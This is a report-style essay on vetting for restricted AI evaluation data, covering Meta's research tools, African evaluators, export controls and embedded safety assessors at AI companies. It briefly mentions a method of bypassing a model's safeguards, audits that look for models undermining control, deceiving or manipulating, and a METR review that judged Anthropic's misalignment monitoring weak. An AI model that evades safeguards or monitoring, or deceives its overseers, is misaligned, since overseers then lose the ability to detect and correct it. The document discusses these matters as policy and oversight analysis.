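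Still, the NIH cases show that a determined person can get past an affiliation check by going through a professor or inventing a job. A gatekeeper who looks at people's previous work may do better. British authorities blocked one of Pesta's co-authors and some European colleagues from a national genetic database because they were "not bona fide researchers". Affiliation did make misuse traceable in the UK Biobank case, as defenders of vetting would expect. UK Biobank says it identified the projects behind the listed data and banned the individuals and institutions responsible.

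### Findings by people outside research

The benefit from an honest outsider, *b* in the example, is even harder to estimate. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney suspended, helped document that its image generator reproduced copyrighted work, though he had no research institution. McIntire, a newspaper reporter who would not have qualified for the NIH data, gave the first detailed account of how the agency lost control of it. But McIntire did this without seeing the restricted material, working from government records, interviews and emails that a lawsuit had made public.

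Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter, did need data access. In 2020 he set up an automated Twitter account that listed the sources of Facebook's most engaging link posts in the United States each day. It used CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, which Facebook's owner, now called Meta, had bought in 2016. Partisan outlets and right-wing commentators regularly dominated the list, which embarrassed Facebook executives, according to CJR's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle* (2024). Meta's Nick Clegg objected that CrowdTangle couldn't measure how many people saw a post and covered only "a narrow cake slice of a cake slice". His objection to the method was reasonable, and other people could assess it because they could use CrowdTangle too.

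Southen had a co-author, and Fabio Giglietto, an Italian professor, helped Roose build the account. None of this material was restricted test data. If vetting excludes everyone without an institutional affiliation, there will be no findings from them about restricted data to count.

### Journalists and the Meta Content Library

In March 2024 Meta announced that it would close CrowdTangle that August and offer researchers the Meta Content Library instead. Both tools provide platform data, where the main worry is users' privacy rather than weapons, but the same company's move from an open tool to a vetted one makes it possible to see who lost access.

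Axios' *Meta shuts down data tool widely used by journalists* (2024) reported that applications for the Meta Content Library went to a research consortium at the University of Michigan. Applicants had to be affiliated with an academic institution or a nonprofit that had scientific or public interest research as "a primary purpose or core activity", which excluded commercial news organisations. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meta has pulled the plug on CrowdTangle* (2024) reported that a nonprofit newsroom couldn't tell whether it qualified. The Bureau had used CrowdTangle to investigate pandemic misinformation. According to Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool*, tens of thousands of people had access to CrowdTangle, but Meta had reportedly let only several hundred into the Library.

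Meta went ahead despite protests from researchers and nonprofits (Ortutay, 2024), but it offered excluded people some alternatives. In a letter to US senators, Meta pointed those without an academic or nonprofit affiliation to the analytics in its business software. Journalists could also work through an institution that had access, though Nieman Lab noted that the Michigan consortium's members were mostly universities and colleges. Nieman Lab also reported that fact-checking organisations that help Meta identify misinformation were already using the Library, while reporters at commercial outlets couldn't apply. This resembles the sponsor relationships around some AI tests.

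Meta also argued that the Library was better. It includes comments and view counts, which CrowdTangle lacked, and covers more accounts. CJR and two other groups investigated jointly and accepted some of this, but found that the Library had fewer features than CrowdTangle on eleven key topics. Giglietto said that Roose's daily list would no longer be possible, because the Library restricted exports.

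Meta has since changed who reviews applications. In December 2025 a French organisation that gives researchers secure access to data, known as CASD, took over from Michigan, and applications moved to a website that Meta runs, as Meta (2025) announced. The process now works like this:

1. The applicant gives an organisational email address and a link to their profile on the organisation's website. Meta does not accept personal email addresses or links to personal websites, code repositories or social media. Someone with no profile page can explain why, and CASD may ask for documents.
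2. The applicant describes the research, in English, and says which data it needs.
3. CASD checks eligibility, which takes two to three weeks. It can ask for more information twice. If the application is still incomplete after that, it fails and the applicant has to start again.
4. Meta then processes the application, usually for another two to three weeks. Approval lasts two years.

The freelance reporter could choose "Journalism, news and media" as a field and "Independent researcher" as a role on the form, but would still have to name an organisation. According to Meta's *Get access*, this must be an accredited academic institution or a nonprofit whose main purpose or core activity is research. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) confirms that journalists can apply if they belong to such an organisation. A reporter at a commercial newspaper is therefore ineligible, however good their record,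 while a master's student with a university profile page can apply. NTI's legitimacy checks are looser because they allow for a reasonable explanation at the lower risk levels.

Some newsrooms now study social media posts without the Library. Deutsche Welle in Germany, Chequeado in Argentina and Rappler in the Philippines have begun using Arbiter, which gathers posts from several platforms and analyses them with language models, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Two Years Ago, Meta Killed CrowdTangle* (2026). Arbiter gets its data from platforms' own interfaces, academic collections and companies that copy posts from the web. Journalists can do this because the posts are public. Nobody can assemble a substitute for a restricted test this way, so a test owner who copied Meta's eligibility rules would exclude newspapers more completely than Meta has.

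### Why reporters struggle with non-disclosure terms

A reporter who is given access may still be unable to report what they find, because non-disclosure terms can block all the steps that reporting a serious accusation usually requires. These include naming who is responsible, showing the evidence to an editor and a lawyer, asking an outside expert to check it, and giving the accused a chance to reply.

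In 2024 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism objected that Library users couldn't publish any personal data, so a newsroom couldn't name someone it had found inciting violence. Under terms updated in December 2025, Meta now lets users publish personal data they found through its tools if it relates to their approved purpose. But the terms' definition of a publishable result seems to require Meta's express permission as well. A cautious newspaper lawyer would probably ask for it, which would warn Meta about the story.

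Other clauses are harder on reporters than on academics. Meta treats everything in the Library as confidential, including public posts, and doesn't apply the usual exception for information the user already knew. Users can't share their access with anyone, so an editor who wants to check evidence in the Library needs separate approval. Meta can also end the agreement at any time "for any or no reason". But it doesn't ask to review manuscripts based solely on Library data, which is better than many companies' terms for outside testers.

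Some researchers use the Library's programming interface inside a secure system at the University of Michigan. SOMAR, which runs the system, asks applicants to confirm that they will do only statistical analysis and will not "investigate specific individuals or organizations". A sociologist can usually agree to this, but an investigative reporter would have to give up the investigation to do so.

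Many of these restrictions exist to protect privacy, but test questions contain little or no personal data, so a test owner has no similar reason to stop a reporter from naming the people or companies responsible for a bad test. Hazardous questions create a different conflict. If the freelance reporter discovers that the answer key is wrong on a question about a dangerous virus, printing the question and the right answer would prove the story but might help an attacker. The reporter could safely say that four out of five virologists rejected the official answer, without printing either, but readers would have to take the reporter's word for it.

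An agreement could handle this by covering the editor, lawyer and chosen experts from the start, and letting someone other than the owner check the draft for hazardous details within a few days. Some reporters would still refuse to sign because they can't know in advance what they are promising to keep quiet about. The owner could offer these reporters a briefing from an independent expert who has read the questions.

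### Measuring who gets kept out

Owners could start by publishing refusal rates for each type of applicant. Meta already publishes some figures under an EU code on disinformation. From July to December 2025, it received 375 applications for the Library, approved 289, was still reviewing 76 and recorded 10 as withdrawn. Those three groups account for all 375 applications, but Meta also lists 37 rejections. If those are counted, Meta refused about 11% of the applications it either approved or rejected. The median wait was 31 days for the outside review and another nine for access.

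Meta breaks the figures down by region but not by type of applicant, so they don't show how journalists or people with unusual employers fared. By the same calculation, it rejected about 4% of applicants inside the EU and 13% outside. These groups are too broad to explain the gap, since the non-EU group includes both American universities and researchers in sanctioned countries. The EU figure is also based on just three rejections.

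Refusal rates also leave out everyone who never applies, and at the Library that group may be large. By the end of 2025 just over 1,200 researchers had access to the Library, far fewer than had used CrowdTangle. Many CrowdTangle users were publishers tracking their own traffic, who may not have wanted a research tool, so the drop doesn't measure how many critics were excluded, but it is much larger than an 11% refusal rate would suggest. An owner could estimate exclusion more accurately by also counting people who open the form and abandon it, and by surveying reporters and independent researchers who never applied.

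A gap in refusal rates isn't proof of unfairness either. Unaffiliated applicants might send weaker proposals or have nowhere secure to keep the file. Matched applications can separate these explanations. Researchers who study hiring discrimination send employers pairs of CVs that differ only in, say, the name at the top, and compare the replies. The same approach could work here:

1. Write a set of applications with realistic projects, experience and storage plans.
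2. Make two versions of each, identical except that one names a university and the other says "independent".
3. Randomly assign the versions so that no reviewer sees both.
4. Compare approvals, waiting times, requests for more information and the terms offered.

If the true approval rates were 90% and 70%, the study would need roughly 60 applications of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a gap as large as the one in the invented example, ten of each would be enough. A small nonprofit that gets a dozen requests a year would notice even ten fake applications, so several owners would have to take part.

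Sending fake applications without permission would be a bad idea because it would involve the same deception as the invented university job that fooled the NIH, and a gatekeeper might send hazardous material to a person who doesn't exist. Data owners could instead agree to the study in advance, mix the test applications in with real ones and make sure no files go out. They could also give old applications to new reviewers after changing or removing the affiliation. Reviewers who know about a study may be more careful than usual, so either method could understate the bias.

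Matched applications would show how much affiliation affects a decision. To judge whether it should, owners would need to know whether unaffiliated recipients misuse material more often than affiliated ones. At the NIH's recorded rate of one lapse per 1,460 approvals, an owner who approved 100 people a year would wait more than 14 years, on average, for a single lapse. Several owners would have to start approving unaffiliated people and then pool their records for a long time to compare the two groups.

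## What access researchers in the Global South get

A study with matched applications could also swap a university in Boston for one in Nairobi and see whether gatekeepers treat the two differently. That would measure how vetting limits access for researchers in the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). These researchers also face barriers that have little to do with how a gatekeeper reads an application. A government may bar people of certain nationalities whatever their record, and a researcher who gets the questions may lack the money or computing power to test models on them.

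Fairer vetting can remove only some of the barriers facing researchers in the Global South, so it matters which barrier is keeping them out. Most of the evidence concerns joint tests between governments, access to models, and biological tools, and very little concerns requests for restricted test questions.

### Designing a test and controlling what it runs on

The most detailed evidence comes from *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, which Sumaya Nur Adan and six colleagues published in November 2026. They work at Oxford, the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg and the Centre for AI Security and Access. Their framework, PAAI, asks four questions about an evaluation:

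- **Power:** Who decides what to test and how, and who controls the computers, data, funding and models that the test needs?
- **Access:** On what terms do evaluators get those resources, and can the provider take them back?
- **Adequacy:** Is the test rigorous, and does it suit the places where people will use the AI system?
- **Independence:** Can the evaluators choose what to test, publish the results and keep going without anyone else's approval?

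Under Power, the study separates design authority from infrastructure authority. A team with full design authority sets the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score an answer. A team that writes or translates tasks under somebody else's rules has a smaller share of that authority. Infrastructure authority is control over whatever the test runs on. A team might write an excellent test of mobile-money fraud but have no way to use it if the only organisation able to run it loses interest.

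### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues searched academic databases, policy reports and public code repositories for evaluations carried out between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Each project had to evaluate something identifiable, concern African languages, institutions, users or settings, and have enough public documentation to answer at least two of the four questions. Three researchers coded every project independently and discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

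| Project | Who controlled the design | Who controlled the infrastructure | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual joint test (Kenya's role) | Outsiders | Outsiders | None |
| Agentic joint test (Kenya's role) | Shared | Outsiders | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech and Google study of medical AI | Outsiders | Outsiders | Not assessed |
| Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound | Outsiders | Outsiders | Not assessed |
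| Uhura, science and truthfulness questions in six languages | Africans | Outsiders | Partial |
| AfroBench, 64 languages | Africans | Outsiders | Partial |
| IrokoBench, 17 languages | Africans | Outsiders | Partial |
| Lelapa AI's InkubaLM, a small language model | Africans | Shared | Partial |
| Sunbird AI, speech recognition | Africans | Africans | High |
| SAfriSenti, sentiment in tweets | Africans | Africans | High |
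| Kenyan critique of HealthBench | Africans | None used | Critique only |
| Rwandan review of AI in universities | Africans | None used | Analysis only |

Only Sunbird and SAfriSenti were highly independent. Sunbird, in Uganda, studied how much recorded speech a system needs to learn Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for the roughly 20 hours it used on high-end processors. The South African universities behind SAfriSenti collected more than 115,000 tweets in five languages, and native-speaking volunteers helped label them. The universities used their own computers and paid cloud services, without dedicated funding.

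Leading the design was never enough on its own to give a team more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues accept that their definitions partly build in the link between infrastructure and independence, but they present this result as something the cases add. Their coding rules nearly guarantee it. Under those rules, a team is partially independent if it controls design and publication but depends on infrastructure that someone can withdraw, which describes almost any team that designs a test and runs it on borrowed resources. The cases are more useful for showing how common that position is and how little money Sunbird and SAfriSenti needed to avoid it.

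The rules also treat a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource, because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the funded period. They treat free credits from an AI or cloud company as only partly the evaluator's own. The distinction seems reasonable, since the Hewlett Foundation doesn't sell the models that Sunbird might want to criticise. But a foundation can decline to renew a grant, and then Sunbird would have to stop too.

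Sunbird trained the models it evaluated, and the SAfriSenti team adapted existing ones, so neither needed an AI company's permission. None of the 12 projects had documented access to a model before its release or to the inner workings of a company's closed model, so high independence here doesn't mean a team could test a leading AI model for dangerous capabilities.

The Barcelona study shows that a lack of hardware isn't always what keeps researchers in the Global South from running studies. Hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans, and ten co-authors from African institutions received credit for collecting images. Researchers in Spain designed the study and did the analysis on a single consumer-grade graphics card.

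### Kenya's part in the 2025 agentic exercise

Since 2024 an international network of government AI safety institutes has run three joint tests, and Kenya is its only African member. The latest, in July 2025, concerned AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email or file search to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe how the institutes divided the work on fraud and leaks of private information:

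1. The institutes adapted most of the tasks from public tests. Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools an agent would need to attempt them. The full set had 156 tasks in each language.
2. The institutes translated the tasks and tools from English into eight other languages. Kenya handled Kiswahili.
3. Singapore ran two models on all the tasks, using its own testing platform, Moonshot.
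4. Two further AI models judged whether the agents had behaved safely. People then judged the same results, following Singapore's guide, and Kenyan staff did this for Kiswahili.
5. Singapore led the overall analysis. Kenyan staff analysed the Kiswahili results and are among the report's authors.

This was a bigger role than Kenya had in the multilingual exercise of February 2025, when its staff only marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the Kiswahili section of the report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). But there is no record of Kenya running a model in either exercise. France, South Korea and Australia, which like Kenya contributed to the design of the agentic test without leading it, all ran models.

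Running the models gave those institutes options that Kenya may not have had. Singapore's main results came from one run per model and language, so an odd Kiswahili score could have been due to chance. South Korea repeated each of its own tests five times. France noticed that the instructions for the AI judges asked them to work out something the organisers already knew, so it wrote new instructions and tried them on a model it hosted itself. If Kenyan staff had spotted the same problem, they could have reported it, but as far as the public record shows, they could not have tested a fix.

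Kenya had more say over the scores than the table suggests. The published pass rates used the human verdicts, so Kenyan staff decided whether each Kiswahili result passed, although the scoring rules came from the lead institute's framework, as Adan and colleagues stress. This mattered because the AI judges disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The developer of one judge says it supports only English.

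Vetting caused none of these problems. Kenya's institute was a full member of the network, and most of the tasks came from public tests. In the multilingual exercise, both models tested were downloadable. Adan and colleagues found that the institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no public record of computing power set aside for it.

### Canada, and what the records leave out

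A lack of money may not explain why Kenya didn't run models. Canada, a rich country with plenty of AI researchers, has no documented record of running a model in any of the three exercises either. It translated, annotated and analysed results in Cantonese and Farsi and helped to analyse the cybersecurity tests. It may simply have agreed to do the language work.

Adan and colleagues draw this comparison themselves, from 29 records that each describe what one institute did in one exercise. Ten institutes and three exercises would make 30, but the United States did not take part in the last exercise. The report on the 2024 pilot names only the three institutes that led it, so seven of the records list the institute's role as undocumented. Only the other 22 have any information about a role. One of those shows that the United States contributed to the analysis in February 2025 without running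 anything, which does not suggest that it lacked computers.

These records all come from public documents, so something marked "not documented" may still have happened. Lead institutes may have described their own work more fully than other people's. The documents also can't show whether an institute chose its role or had to accept it. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants, which should help, because Kenyan and Canadian staff presumably know why they didn't run the models.

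The study's choice of projects is a more serious limit on what it can show about vetting. It covers only evaluations that people carried out and documented, so it couldn't easily have included a team that asked for restricted questions, got refused and gave up. It therefore has no example of an African researcher failing a vetting check for test data. It also doesn't cover Latin America or most of Asia.

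### A citation that doesn't show where evaluators are

Adan and colleagues cite another paper for the claim that people in the Global South are consistently underrepresented as evaluators. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. They scored, from 0 to 3, how much detail each gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64.

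But Reuel and colleagues recorded the region of each model's developer, not of its evaluators. An evaluation of an American model by a team in Lagos would count under North America. Their finding that outsiders mostly test American and Chinese models therefore doesn't show where those outsiders live. The claim may well be true, but this paper doesn't establish it.

The paper by Reuel and colleagues contains some weaker evidence of neglect. Its list of model makers includes none from sub-Saharan Africa or Latin America, and only one from South Asia. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at organisations that develop models, and got far fewer replies from outside Europe and North America than from within them. They say their focus on prominent models may explain part of the pattern. A survey of evaluators could settle the matter by recording where each one works and whether they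 have ever applied for restricted material.

### When a passport matters more than a record

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It argued that the flaws this method exposed were minor and that other public models could find them too.

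Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The order relied on export controls, which normally govern goods and technical information that cross a border. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that giving a foreigner access can count as a "deemed export" even if both the person and the technology are in the United States. Under the order's terms, a Kenyan student at MIT would have lost access, regardless of academic record, while an American studying in Nairobi would have kept it. The order also applied to non-American staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

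The government reversed the order in stages:

- **June 26:** It allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 stayed offline, as O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported.
- **June 30:** It lifted the controls on both models.
- **July 1:** Anthropic restored access.

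All the organisations on the June 26 list were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). So for a few days a Kenyan engineer at a company on the list could use Mythos 5 despite the nationality rule, but a Kenyan professor in Nairobi couldn't.

Anthropic itself had been widening access. Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations an earlier model called Claude Mythos Preview so that they can fix flaws in their software, began in April with about 50 partners. Anthropic then announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, provided that each met its security requirements. The Free Press Journal reported that India was one of the new countries. These partners use the model to find flaws in their own systems and are not its critics, but the expansion shows that a company can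 approve organisations abroad when the law allows it.

The June order concerned models and lasted less than three weeks, but it could still be a useful guide to what might happen with test data. Officials had to stretch the definition of a deemed export to cover people typing questions into a model on an American server. A file of unpublished technical questions and answers looks more like the technical information that deemed-export rules already covered.

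Judging applicants more fairly won't solve this problem, but an owner could apply for an export licence or publish any questions that don't need protecting. Reddie notes that models anyone can download have so far escaped export restrictions, partly because nobody can contain them after publication. An owner could also say which countries its export restrictions affect, since terms as vague as SecureBio's might put off an eligible student in Nairobi.

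### Who counts as a trusted user

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is building an AI platform to speed up the response to a new disease. The platform will combine tools and data on pathogens. CEPI wants researchers and health officials worldwide to be able to use it, but some of the material could help an attacker. Like NTI's framework, CEPI's plan calls for stricter checks on people who want riskier material.

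CEPI and the World Health Organization's African office discussed the plan at a workshop in Nairobi on March 3 and 4, 2026. According to Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, participants said that decisions about which users to trust and which institutions are legitimate should depend on context. They also wanted the bodies overseeing those decisions to be representative, transparent and trusted. Carter is the consultant who co-wrote NTI's framework, which acknowledges that common measures of legitimacy disadvantage people in the Global South.

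Carter and Olsen also say that CEPI needs to define clear, objective criteria in advance. This is in tension with judging each case in context. A rule such as "five papers in international journals" lets applicants tell whether they qualify, but it would exclude a good public health laboratory that mostly writes reports for its own ministry. The laboratory might pass if the rule were "a suitable record for the applicant's setting", but only if the person deciding knows what a good record looks like there. One way to combine the two approaches would be to publish a list of acceptable evidence that includes ministry reports and letters from national health agencies, and to put people from the region on the panel that reviews the evidence.

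The account is short and comes from two people who work for CEPI. It omits who attended and whether any of them had ever been refused access. It also concerns biological data and tools, not test questions. But someone guarding a test has the same problem of recognising a legitimate institution in an unfamiliar country, and a small American nonprofit is less likely than CEPI to have a colleague in Nairobi to ask.

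### What fairer vetting would change

Fairer vetting would most help competent people who are rejected because the gatekeeper doesn't recognise their institution or kind of experience. Masakhane, a community of African researchers, produced Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench, a quarter of the projects in the study. A form that asks for one employer and its track record in AI safety would probably miss most of such a group's qualifications. Accepting published tests as evidence would fix that with almost no extra effort.

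It would also help researchers who apply for free computing, because those programmes do their own vetting. The IrokoBench team depended on five short-term sources of money, credits and other support. Adan and colleagues looked at the published terms of the programmes that the African projects used and found that none offered long-term access that renewed automatically. None of the commercial programmes disclosed its rules on what researchers may publish. A well-funded team at an American university can skip these applications and pay for the same service, so an unfair or slow decision does more harm to a team that can't pay.

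Fairer decisions don't create more credits, though. The study cites a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has the computing power it needs. It also cites research showing that AI models cost more to use in languages with little training data, and companies usually price them in dollars, so they become even more expensive when a local currency falls.

How much this matters depends heavily on the test. Suppose the student in Nairobi gets the 322 questions in SecureBio's virology test. If each question and answer uses 5,000 tokens, the chunks of text that AI companies charge for, one run uses about 1.6 million. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, one run costs about $24 and five cost about $120. That is a lot for some students but not impossible, so for this test a refusal from the owner would probably be the bigger obstacle. Tests of agents can cost far more because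 an agent may take many steps on each task, and testing a large downloadable model privately requires expensive hardware.

For joint tests, Adan and colleagues recommend giving each participant its own access to models and computing power, with written terms that last several years. They also want each participant to lead at least one part of the test, including the scoring, and to be free to publish separately and reuse the tasks it helped build. Allowing reuse would require very little from the organisers. With that right and a modest computing budget, Kenya's institute could run its ten fraud tasks on each new model without waiting for another international exercise.

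## Whether approval by developers, sponsors or governments weakens criticism

Well-funded evaluators also have to bargain for the right to publish separately, which Adan and colleagues want for Kenya's institute. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies, and some of the terms are public. Most of this work concerns models and company records, so it is only partly relevant to test data. But one group at OpenAI will read some of the company's unpublished tests, which are restricted evaluation data.

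If approval weakens criticism, reports by approved assessors are likely to be lenient toward the company or incomplete. Those published so far contain some harsh judgments, but they also omit a lot of evidence at the company's request.

### METR's access at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and assesses their risks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has "employee-like access" to the company. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the material to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. It wants evaluators who have expertise and hold no equity in the company. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but METR has more access and broader rights to publish.

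Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides which passages fall into those categories. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but unlike METR's employees, bank examiners don't need permission to stay from the institution they examine.

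METR had already been working at Anthropic for two months when the company announced this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, were there from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

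METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it because it thought the material could help other AI developers move faster. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which seems broader than the preset categories. METR was free to disclose the removal, state its main conclusions about risk, and print a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

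Readers know that some evidence is missing and roughly what kind, but they can't judge how well it supports the estimate. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so a second reader who starts from different assumptions would be useful.

### British MPs ask for the full report

The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked to see the full version in a letter to Anthropic from its chair, Liam Byrne, on November 27, 2026. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. White (2026) called the missing information "highly commercially sensitive" and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

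Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne argued that a company with a good reason not to publish something can still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. Test owners apply the same reasoning when they share restricted questions under a data use agreement. Anthropic could answer that other parliaments would soon ask too.

A parliamentary committee would pass any affiliation check, and no one suspects it of wanting to build a rival model, yet it couldn't get the material METR's staff had read. A developer's approval can therefore exclude people whom other forms of vetting would admit. An owner who restricts a test for commercial reasons could also exclude them.

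### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get employee-like access there as well. On November 16 the company named four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own task:

- **Apollo Research**, which studies whether AI models deceive people, is sending six people for four months. They'll look for signs that models undermine attempts to control them, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes.
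- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- **Goodfire**, which analyses the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

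Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire reportedly turned down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it adds little independent criticism.

The terms most relevant to test data are Transluce's, set out in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff can read selected non-public tests and many transcripts of earlier test runs, and can try some of their own tests on the models. OpenAI must approve each staff member, can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and decides on any request for more access. Transluce isn't taking payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs.

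Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it early and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. If that model did badly on a test and the released models did well, the public would read only about the released ones. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes.

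Transluce will report publicly what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. Few others who request restricted material are able to publish such a clear record. A test owner could let its approved auditors do the same without revealing any test questions.

Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, let OpenAI request the redaction of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

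OpenAI may also want reports delayed. Its principles for outside assessors include time to fix the problems they find before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible when a report would show attackers how to get past a safeguard, but it also lets the company announce a fix before the report comes out.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
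|---|---|---|
| Who was chosen | METR, with six staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Scope | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | A particular task for each assessor |
| Redaction | Preset categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information; for Transluce, also all results on internal-only models |
| Delay | Anthropic checks reports for material to redact | OpenAI sees Transluce's report in advance and can ask assessors for time to fix problems |
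| Contact with employees | About fifteen interviews in the first assessment | For Apollo, pre-approved employees; others only after involving OpenAI |

### What critics of OpenAI's programme say

Several AI safety researchers said the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Von Arx said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks access to employees matters because employees tell outsiders what the outsiders are missing.

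Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed the month before, wrote that the company wanted to "quietly walk back" Altman's promise. Korbak has an obvious grievance, but he had also been the technical contact for outside evaluators and so knew what they needed.

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for giving them statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

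Both sides can be right, since access can be both deep and narrow. The narrowness is probably the worse problem for a critic. An assessor with a fixed task can report that the company did badly at it, but may never learn that a different task would have revealed more. Similarly, an auditor of a private test might learn more from the messages in which its writers argued over a doubtful answer than from the answer key.

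### METR's harsh review

Approved reviewers can still be very critical. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 20, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. The three METR researchers thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

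For this review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from an internal version of the report, without employee-like access. Older terms let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback but did not change its conclusions.

Privileged access also made the review harsher. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a hostile critic couldn't have discovered this without access.

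METR's team also stayed at Anthropic for another nine days, until its assessment was due to end. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had also been giving METR unredacted material for months, including the report assessed in METR's March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

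Other companies use similar terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers supplied their most capable internal models and approved what non-public information METR could disclose. In all of these cases, the developer has more control over the disclosure of supporting facts than over the evaluator's conclusions, so approval seems to weaken criticism mainly by making it harder to check.

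### People who never get in

These reviews can't show how a developer treats people it doesn't admit. METR is well known, and vetoing its work might have embarrassed the developer more than the review did. A freelance reporter has much less protection, because Anthropic could decline their request without anyone noticing.

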